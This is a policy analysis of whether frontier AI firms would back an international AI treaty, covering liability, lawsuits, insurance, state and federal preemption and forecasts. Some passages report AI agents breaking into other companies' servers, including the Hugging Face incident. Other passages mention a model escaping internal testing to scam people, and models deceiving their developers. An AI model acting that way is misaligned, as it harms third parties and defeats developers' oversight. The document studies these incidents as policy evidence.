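Customers might also resist a higher price. Refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, whereas companies have started to limit how much their engineers spend on AI, according to Hindustan Times. Safeguards can also make a product less attractive. Anthropic's troubles in the third quarter included problems with how Fable retains customers' data, according to thezvi.

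A treaty could instead make existing models more profitable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used at most 27 percent of its computing power to serve customers and at least two-thirds for training, research and internal work. If every developer had to train less, Anthropic could use some of that computing power to serve customers it now turns away. Its models would also stay current for longer because replacements would arrive more slowly. Such a treaty would resemble a quota more than a substitute, and it would work only if Chinese open-weight developers also had to slow down.

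That possibility depends on what the treaty limits. Anthropic has commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power, according to Financial Express. An earlier count put its contracts at $630 billion, and Tully (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company could not cancel 70 percent of that amount. Under a limit on training, Anthropic could use its chips for other work, but a limit on total computing power could leave it paying for chips it was not allowed to run.

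The other view is that capability has no substitute. OpenAI and Anthropic sell capability, so a treaty that limits it would limit their whole business. That makes them more like the oil companies before Kyoto than like DuPont. Google, Microsoft and Meta have other large businesses, as DuPont did, yet they have asked for less regulation than OpenAI and Anthropic.

Investors have also paid for growth that a treaty might prevent. Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion was more than 40 times its revenue over the previous 12 months. A limit on new models could sharply reduce its share price, even if its current profits rose.

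At present, it seems that a treaty limiting capability would create no profitable new product for AI firms to sell. A treaty that required testing without limiting capability could make certified models profitable, though a single firm probably couldn't dominate that market as DuPont hoped to dominate the market for CFC substitutes.

Anthropic's shareholders may not have the final say. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The founders could therefore support a treaty that lowered the share price or oppose one that raised it.

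## Lawsuits, insurance and legal liability

Courts can make AI companies pay for harm under existing law. Under ordinary American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, a victim usually has to show that a company's carelessness caused the injury. Nobody yet knows how judges and juries will apply this to chatbots and AI agents, so a company cannot predict what it might owe. A treaty could make this risk more predictable by defining companies' duties, capping damages, protecting companies that follow safety rules, or sending all claims to one country's courts.

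### What a cap would be worth

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the firm's owners can lose only $100 billion, so their expected loss is $1 billion a year. A treaty that capped the firm's liability at $20 billion would cut the owners' expected loss to $200 million. They would accept up to $800 million a year in safety costs in exchange for the cap.

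Bankruptcy already limits what the owners can lose, so a liability cap is worth much less to a small firm than to a large one. The owners of a firm worth $1.5 trillion would bear the whole $500 billion, and the same cap would save them $4.8 billion a year. Frontier AI firms therefore have more reason to want a cap as their valuations rise.

Safety rules can help a company in court even if they don't formally shield it from liability. In a negligence case, following a recognized standard is evidence that the company took reasonable care, though a jury can still decide otherwise. A treaty could supply such a standard, but so could an American law.

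### The main suits

Most of the suits over harm by AI systems are against OpenAI. The table shows the main ones as of early December 2026.

| Who is suing | Filed | What they allege or want | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents of Adam Raine, 16 | 2025 | ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide | OpenAI denies causing his death |
| Victims of the Florida State University shooting | Three suits | ChatGPT helped the suspected gunman | OpenAI asked for dismissal in October |
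| Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada | 37 suits, April and September 2026 | OpenAI failed to warn the police | OpenAI wants the first seven heard in Canada |
| Florida | June 2026 | An order against new models without outside oversight | Motion pending in November |
| Eight other states | October 2026 | Penalties and limits on self-improving AI | Early |
| Four nonprofits, against five companies | November 2026 | An order against more capable models | Early |

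OpenAI's defenses could remove much of the pressure from lawsuits if judges accept them. In the Raine case, OpenAI blamed the boy's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in the Florida State cases, the company argued that product liability law does not apply because ChatGPT is not a product, and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information it supplied. Families were still fighting OpenAI in a San Francisco court at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

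The eight states rely mainly on a different theory. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that they accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. A company could reduce this kind of liability by promising less. It could also point to an official test of its model, so a certificate from that test would have some legal value. The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, but they sued separately. With Florida's case, nine state courts may now rule on many of the same claims.

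None of the suits in the table names a Chinese developer, so any award or court order would burden only American firms. OpenAI has already made a similar complaint. When Florida asked a judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, an OpenAI spokesperson called for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. This is the clearest sign that a lawsuit has made a frontier AI firm want common rules. But the spokesperson was offering to work with Florida and other states, and a national law would meet the request.

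### The suit to stop development

On November 12, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which develops Grok, from building or releasing any system more capable than their best current one. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the nonprofits are relying on the state's unfair competition law and argue that the companies violate California's policies on frontier AI safety, public nuisance and unauthorized access to computers.

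That law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm AI is causing, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*. Even if the court accepts this, it may be reluctant to halt a whole industry under a general business statute.

Even a small chance of such an order could make a treaty more attractive. Suppose the firm in the decision rule sees a 10 percent chance of an order that would leave it worth 20 instead of 100. The value of carrying on without new rules falls from 100 to 92, and the threshold for preferring a treaty falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. This calculation assumes that both a treaty and a national law would remove the threat, for example by authorizing development under set conditions. If Congress could remove the threat through a milder law, the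 firm would have little reason to seek a treaty.

The suit also uses the executives' own warnings against them, citing Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. If such remarks hurt firms in court, company lawyers may discourage executives from describing the danger in public. Litigation could then give firms more reason to want a treaty but make them less vocal about it.

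### Claims over the break-ins

The agent break-ins are simpler cases because no customer or outside criminal stood between the company and the damage. Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out that these companies can still dispute what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable.

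So far, the break-ins have mainly been used as evidence in lawsuits brought by parties other than the hacked companies. The eight states cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tested its agents. A New York Times editorial, reprinted as DT Next's *Product liability*, argues that the hacked companies can sue too. They might not win much, because compensation depends largely on the harm done. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, describes the data known to be compromised by late July as fairly benign, mostly answers to a test. An incident that alarms experts may therefore cost the developer very little in court.

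Porcaro would apply strict liability to advanced AI, so that a company pays for the harm its activity causes however careful it was. American courts already treat dynamite blasting this way. He argues that advanced AI also poses some risk that no precaution can remove, and that strict liability would spare juries from having to decide what careful AI research looks like. The Times editorial suggests that state legislatures could adopt a similar standard. Strict liability would make a cap more attractive to firms, because complying with safety rules would no longer help them defend themselves in court.

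The companies also face federal investigations. On September 30, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry. Earlier that month, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC can sue companies and often settles for orders that last 20 years. A Senate inquiry cannot impose penalties, though it can lead to a bill. These investigations add to the pressure for national rules but don't give firms a direct reason to want a treaty.

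### What insurers will cover

By October 2025, OpenAI had arranged about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. That was about 0.5 percent of what it had raised from investors. Insurers feared enormous jury awards against young companies. OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money for claims and had discussed creating its own insurance company, according to Liberal.gr.

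Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but a bank or hospital that loses this coverage may ask the AI developer to promise to pay for any losses.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it might not be able to insure itself adequately. It warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that a serious incident at any frontier AI firm could lead to sweeping regulation that hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The risk of such regulation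 gives Anthropic a better reason to want rules for its competitors than the risk of being sued does, because capping its own damages would not prevent another company's accident.

Companies must list such risks, partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so the warnings may overstate what executives expect. Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. Reactor manufacturers held back until Congress capped their liability, but AI companies went ahead without enough insurance, so they are already earning the profits that a liability cap was supposed to make possible.

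The known legal costs have been affordable. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over books, a third of its revenue that year. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, it would bring in that much revenue in about eight days. thezvi reports that the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. A claim would have to be many times larger than the 2025 settlement to threaten it.

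### Who has asked for protection

OpenAI and Google both sought some protection from liability in their March 2025 advice to the White House, though neither asked for a treaty. OpenAI wanted this protection for companies that joined its proposed federal partnership. Google argued that developers should not be held responsible for misuse of a model when they cannot see or control how customers use it.

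Dean Ball proposed a fuller version of the exchange the following month in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, would certify developers that choose to take part. In return, the developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models.

In *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, on his blog Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that American law has given similar protection to railroads, telecommunications, electricity and the internet. In those cases, national law did what a treaty might do for AI. But Ball would not extend the protection to a company's own tests. He thinks the developer should pay if a model escaped during internal testing and began scamming people, so the protection he favors would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

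Anthropic is asking for new duties without the liability protection that attracted reactor manufacturers. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei would leave companies open to tort claims even if they complied with them. He may think a shield would be unfair or politically impossible, or that Anthropic would fare better in court than its competitors.

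Anthropic's draft bill, which it showed to legislators in the fall, sets the threshold for a catastrophe at a material contribution to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, according to the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. The threshold limits when the government may act against a model, but not how much victims can recover.

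Others also want to keep victims' right to sue. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants companies that comply with federal rules to receive neither immunity nor a presumption in their favor. A Senate bill described in Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* would fine developers at least $1 million a day for skipping mandatory federal evaluations but preserve claims under general tort law. Anthropic earned about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the minimum fine would cost it far less than a long delay.

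### Claims that cross borders

Congress could cap or block suits in American courts without a treaty, even when the victims are foreign, and many foreign victims have chosen to sue there. They include victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the parents of a Lebanese boy, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Point.md's *Autoritățile din Columbia Britanică au dat în judecată OpenAI* reports that British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in California for the costs of the shooting, including replacing the school where it happened.

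On November 13, Ontario's Court of Appeal let Canadian news publishers continue a copyright suit against OpenAI in the province. According to Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026), the court found a good arguable case that some OpenAI companies were doing business in Ontario. It also rejected the argument that the United States was clearly a better place for the case.

OpenAI had asked for American courts in that case but asked for Canadian courts in the Tumbler Ridge cases, as NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports. Both choices make sense for a defendant, because American copyright law has a broad fair use exception and Canada's Supreme Court has limited damages for pain and suffering since 1978. A treaty that sent every claim to one country's courts would remove the risk of being sued twice, but OpenAI might not want it because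 it would also remove this choice.

Congress could also make foreign judgments hard to collect in the United States, as it did in 2010 when it barred American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that did not meet American free speech standards. OpenAI did not show that a Canadian copyright judgment would conflict with American law, according to HeadTopics' *Ontario Court of Appeal allows Canadian publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI*. Even if Congress created such a conflict, a foreign court could still enforce its judgment against the company's money and offices abroad.

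A strong American liability shield could make a treaty more valuable to AI firms by leading foreign victims to sue in their own courts. The European Union is also making claims easier. Its revised product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, covers software and does not require victims to prove carelessness. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product would be much harder to make there.

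### When the pressure would match earlier cases

Liability played little part in DuPont's decision to support limits on CFCs. A person with skin cancer could hardly have proved that ozone loss was the cause, let alone which company's CFCs were responsible. People harmed by AI have better evidence, because chat records and agents' logs can connect a particular company's system to their injury.

AI firms would feel the pressure that reactor manufacturers felt only if someone they depend on refused to deal with uninsured companies. Governments could require insurance before a developer trains or sells a frontier model, and banks, cloud providers or large customers could also demand it. If insurers declined to provide enough coverage, the companies would need a cap on their liability or government backing to continue. Congress could provide either without an international agreement, as it did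 for American reactors in 1957.

The tanker owners' experience is a closer guide to when a firm would want international rules. Their ships called at many coastal countries, and they feared that each would write its own liability law. An AI firm would be in a similar position if several large markets imposed strict liability on foreign developers and their courts began awarding damages in the tens of billions of dollars. The first sign would probably be a judgment that a firm could not avoid by leaving the country, followed by similar suits elsewhere. As of December 2026, the Canadian publishers had established only that an Ontario court could hear their case.

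## Divided national laws and the wish for one standard

Tanker owners feared that each coastal country would write its own liability law. Frontier AI firms already face several different safety laws. American technology companies have spent more than a year trying to replace state laws with a single federal standard, but none of them has asked for a treaty to resolve the differences.

### The rules in December 2026

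The European Union's AI Act carries the largest fines. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also test for dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

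California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

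China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Under rules from August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with the authorities. The service must not produce certain kinds of content, including content that undermines state power. The rules don't cover research that stays inside a company.

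The US federal government has only a voluntary equivalent. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company backing out of its promises would be enough to put the public at risk.

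### One model in three jurisdictions

Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and offers it in France, California and China. Soon afterward, one of its agents breaks into another company's servers.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the law applies | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The company offers the model to the public |
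| Before release | Assess and reduce systemic risks; document the model | Publish a risk plan and a report on the model | Pass a security assessment; register the algorithm |
| After the break-in | Report it, within 5 days under the EU's code of practice if it is serious | Report it within 15 days if it meets the law's definition | Report it within hours if it is large enough |
| Political content | No test | No test | Must satisfy the censors |
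| Main penalty | 3 percent of world revenue | $1 million per violation | Suspension of the service |

The European and Californian duties mostly overlap. One set of tests could supply most of the evidence for both, and a company that always met the shortest deadline would also meet the longer ones. The definitions of a reportable incident differ more. California mainly counts incidents that injure someone or in which a model deceives its own developer, so the break-in might be reportable under European law but not under California's. This makes more work for lawyers, but a company can still obey both laws.

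The political rules are harder to reconcile. A model that satisfied Chinese censors would be a worse product elsewhere, and it could soon break American law. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026), a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would require audits of high-risk AI systems for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. If it passed, a company might need separate versions of such a system for China and the United States. A safety treaty would not help, because the two governments are very unlikely to agree on what a chatbot may say about politics.

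OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the last column is hypothetical for them. Alibaba and DeepSeek are more likely to face all three sets of rules.

American states sometimes impose conflicting duties. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports an example from Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Schruers pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. But this dispute concerns consumer protection, which a treaty on frontier AI would probably not cover.

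### What compliance costs

The largest number in the debate is CCIA's 2025 estimate that federal preemption would save the government about $600 billion through 2035. It has very little to do with compliance. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI, on its own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only a few laws anywhere deal with frontier models.

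A 2021 study for the European Commission offers a more relevant figure, although it concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software. It put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in €330,000 roughly every three minutes. Complying with frontier rules surely costs more, but even 500 compliance staff at $500,000 each would cost Anthropic $250 million a year, or about 0.4 percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

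The European fine is a more serious expense. For Anthropic, the maximum in 2026 is about $138 million, based on its 2025 revenue. In 2027 it will be at least $1 billion, because the company took in more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

A delayed release could cost as much. If a fifth of Anthropic's sales came from the EU and a dispute with regulators stopped those sales for 30 days, the company would lose about $1.1 billion. The real loss would probably be much smaller, since customers could keep using the previous model. Still, the comparison suggests that a large firm should worry more about who can delay its next model than about paperwork.

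### The fight over preemption

Companies that complain about a patchwork of state AI laws have mostly asked Congress to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the Trump administration then tried other ways to override state laws. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws like Colorado's.

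Pressure on individual states had mixed results. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a milder one before any court ruled. In Utah, a Republican's frontier AI bill died after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it.

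In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, the largest developers would have had to undergo audits by licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Two technology trade groups supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed it, and 203 state legislators later signed a letter against the ban on state regulation.

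In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would block states from imposing new duties on frontier developers, but only in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill would bring the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

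Anthropic's draft bill, from October, would have displaced state rules in the same three areas. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop a dangerous model, and that no other federal agency could have stopped one on its own. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep "full authority to legislate" unless there was a strong federal law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The two positions are consistent only if the October draft counts as a strong federal law. Bullock, who later severely criticized the company's lobbying, called the draft "pretty reasonable" at the time but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

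By November 30, Amodei wanted states to be "largely free to adopt stronger protections", according to Common Dreams. Democrats had won the midterm elections in the six weeks since the draft became public. Either Anthropic had changed its view, or it had stopped asking for something it could no longer get.

### After the midterms

People in the AI industry funded both sides of the midterm fight over AI regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a group funded partly by Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million to elect candidates who favored stricter rules. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others, spent at least $54 million to support light federal regulation. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many of the 48 ran in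 safe seats. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta had its own group, created partly to counter state regulation.

The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier law, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original AI law. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, had lost his primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

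*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when Congress meets in January. To pass a bill, they still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which leaves Democrats up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Cato Institute, which favors light regulation, sees the veto as an opportunity for a modest bill. Democrats could also decide that a veto would give them a useful issue for the 2028 election.

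Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act without waiting for Obernolte's agreement. On November 19 she proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would displace only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models. A floor would simplify the rules less than the industry wants, because California could still pass stricter laws, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as stronger.

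States may act before Congress does. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments. Each new state law would give companies another reason to want preemption, but more legislators would then have their own law to defend.

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have made the most drastic proposal, a ban on superintelligent AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines the forbidden systems partly as ones that match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, this might cover models that companies are already close to building. Developers would need a federal charter and have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A company that broke the ban could lose its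 charter, and individuals could spend up to 20 years in prison.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said in September that it was unlikely to pass. A Democratic Congress improves its chances only slightly while Trump can veto it.

The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Congress gave similar instructions before the anti-bribery convention and the Basel accord, and a milder bill could keep this provision while dropping the ban.

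Suppose the firm in the decision rule would be worth 10 under the ban, 80 under a treaty and 100 if it carried on without new rules. It would prefer the treaty if it thought the ban was more than 22 percent likely. At a probability of 5 percent, which seems high for the period before 2029, the firm's expected worth without a treaty would be 95.5, so it would have no reason to ask for one.

### Whether one federal standard would be enough

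A single federal law might give American firms most of the simplicity they want. They would still face European and Chinese law, but they can largely meet Europe's safety duties with the same tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic avoid Chinese law by staying out of the market. A treaty would require dozens of governments to agree to drop or align their rules, and it would save these firms a fairly small expense.

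The industry's own statements support this. At the panel Keith describes, Schruers said that the question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach" and that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective. If the companies want a single national standard, getting one from Congress should weaken their interest in a treaty. Failing to get one would not necessarily strengthen it, since a treaty that set only minimum duties would leave the state laws in place.

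A single federal standard may be enough for rules on testing and disclosure. It is less likely to be enough for rules that limit how fast a company can train new models, because these put American firms at a disadvantage wherever they sell. A federal law on releases can cover Chinese models offered in the United States, so all sellers there have the same duties. But a federal limit on training would also restrict what OpenAI could offer in Paris and São Paulo, while DeepSeek would not be restricted in any market.

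DuPont was in a similar position after the aerosol ban, when it lost sales at home while its European competitors kept theirs. For a company with $68 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent of it from abroad, audits costing $200 million would take 0.3 percent of revenue. If a waiting period let foreign rivals capture a tenth of its foreign sales, the company would lose $2.7 billion, more than 13 times as much. The waiting period that Amodei wants and the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill could therefore give companies a motive to seek a treaty, which the original FRONTIER Act would not.

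The loss would be smaller if slowing the American industry also slowed Chinese developers, or if Congress tightened export controls at the same time. The latest version of the AI Overwatch bill would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced American AI chips or using them remotely. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill.

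The comparison with DuPont also depends on American firms failing to weaken the law. Like the exporters who fought the ban on foreign bribes, AI firms would probably first ask for exemptions or shorter waiting periods, and they could cite competition with China. Backers of Obernolte and Trahan's first draft already used this argument. Representative Erin Houchin said the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

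### Adopting the strictest rule everywhere

Companies can also create a common standard themselves by applying the strictest law they face to all their markets. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls Europe's version of this the Brussels effect. In her account, it happens when a large market has strict rules and can enforce them, producers cannot escape those rules by moving elsewhere, and making separate versions of a product is impractical or expensive.

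The last condition is met when applying the strict rule in markets that do not require it costs a company less than keeping a separate version for those markets. Once a company has tested a model for European regulators, the tests cost nothing more when it sells the same model in Brazil. The extra cost is therefore close to zero, and safety testing should spread. Chinese censorship should not spread, because applying it everywhere would cost a lot when customers elsewhere objected, while the cost of a separate version can be modest because a company can filter the model's answers in one country.

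Legislators also copy each other. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who think the June draft drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Utah's failed bill used the same thresholds as California's law, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and Business Today notes that Anthropic's draft mirrors the language of that law, SB 53. A company that complies with SB 53 would already satisfy much of any federal law Congress is likely to pass.

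A single government's rules have limited force because a company can leave that market or delay a product there. In 2024, Meta decided to withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because it found the regulations too unpredictable. A government with much stricter rules than others would risk more decisions like this, and it would have no promise from other governments to keep their own rules in place.

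When companies sell a product across borders, the strictest country's rule for that product can spread and take the place of a treaty. Rules on training cannot spread this way, because a Chinese developer that sells only at home does not have to follow European or American law. A treaty would do little to simplify compliance for an American firm that already tests every model to the European standard. The firm could still want one to place the same burden on the Chinese developer, particularly if that developer released its models openly and they competed with the American firm's products abroad.

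## Forecasts and how early each condition would show

Forecasters have estimated the chance of an AI treaty, but none of the forecasting questions described here is about whether a company will support one. Anticipating a change in a company's position therefore requires indirect signs, such as incident reports and bills in Congress.

### Forecasts of a treaty

Most of the numbers come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Its question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) asks whether both countries will ratify or otherwise join a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks only whether they will sign one. A third question, *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023), asks about a body to oversee "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful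 enough to change society profoundly. The August 2025 figures in the table come from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*.

| Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China party to a treaty | July 2025 | – | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| US and China party to a treaty | August 2025 | Probably 22 | 16% | 25% | – |
| US and China sign a treaty | January 2025 | 19 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
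| Agency like the IAEA exists | December 2024 | 69 | 50% | – | – |

Forecasters thought signing was about twice as likely as joining. Some gap makes sense, because a country can sign a treaty without ratifying it, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol. Only around 20 people answered each question, so a few unusual opinions can move the result a lot, and the fall from 19 to 16 percent between July and August probably means nothing. The 50 percent forecast for an agency looks high beside the treaty forecasts, although governments could set up an agency without China or without any power to inspect.

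The August figures imply that if the two countries have not joined a treaty by 2030, they have about an 11 percent chance (9/84) of joining one in the following five years, or about 2 percent a year. All of these forecasts predate the 2026 break-ins and the American talks with China, so they are a starting point at best.

A more recent survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy think tank, came closer to asking about binding international rules. The survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how likely it was that by 2035 a multilateral treaty on frontier AI would be in force, with legally binding duties and some verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting. People answered on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so their answers do not translate into probabilities.

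*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports the results of a CFR survey that received 362 responses between April 30 and June 16, 2026. Of those, 237 respondents answered every section. More than 80 percent of respondents expected international AI governance to be closer to fragmented than to coherent in 2035. More than 70 percent thought a serious accident would make it more coherent. A plurality thought a binding multilateral agreement, if one emerged, would most likely start with a deal between the United States and China, which CFR calls a "dim prospect".

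The respondents were mostly foreign policy specialists. CFR recruited them from its own members and a network of partner institutes, and 84 percent of those who gave a location were in North America. They answered before the Hugging Face break-in, so their view of accidents was hypothetical.

Brandt and Segal report that 43 percent of respondents expected a binding treaty to concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands. If those respondents are right, a treaty could protect the leading firms, as Stigler's theory would predict, and so give them a reason to support it. The survey did not ask about companies directly, though one answer option described private firms starting an initiative that states later adopt. That could describe a voluntary scheme like the tanker owners', so choosing it would not imply that firms had asked for a treaty.

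The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel forecast AI's effect on society by 2040, the arrival of human-level AI, and progress on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Those forecasts affect how urgent a treaty might seem, but they don't cover who would back one.

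Small differences in a question's wording can change the forecast considerably. A question on the site Mantic about a joint American and Chinese statement on AI requires an official document that both governments publish with senior endorsement. According to the accompanying rationale, vague safety language is materially more likely than such a document. A useful question about companies would need to be equally precise, for example "Will Anthropic publicly endorse a treaty that obliges the United States to regulate Anthropic?"

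### Signs of each condition

The table lists what an outsider could watch. The lead times come from the dated cases of DuPont and the other industries, except where marked as judgments. All the thresholds are judgments, and others could reasonably set them higher or lower.

| Condition | Public data | How often updated | Threshold | Lead time | Commonest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | Reports from developers, victims and outside evaluators | As incidents occur | Serious physical or economic harm abroad that investigators trace to one firm's model | 16 to 32 months (DuPont, tanker owners) | More reports because firms search harder |
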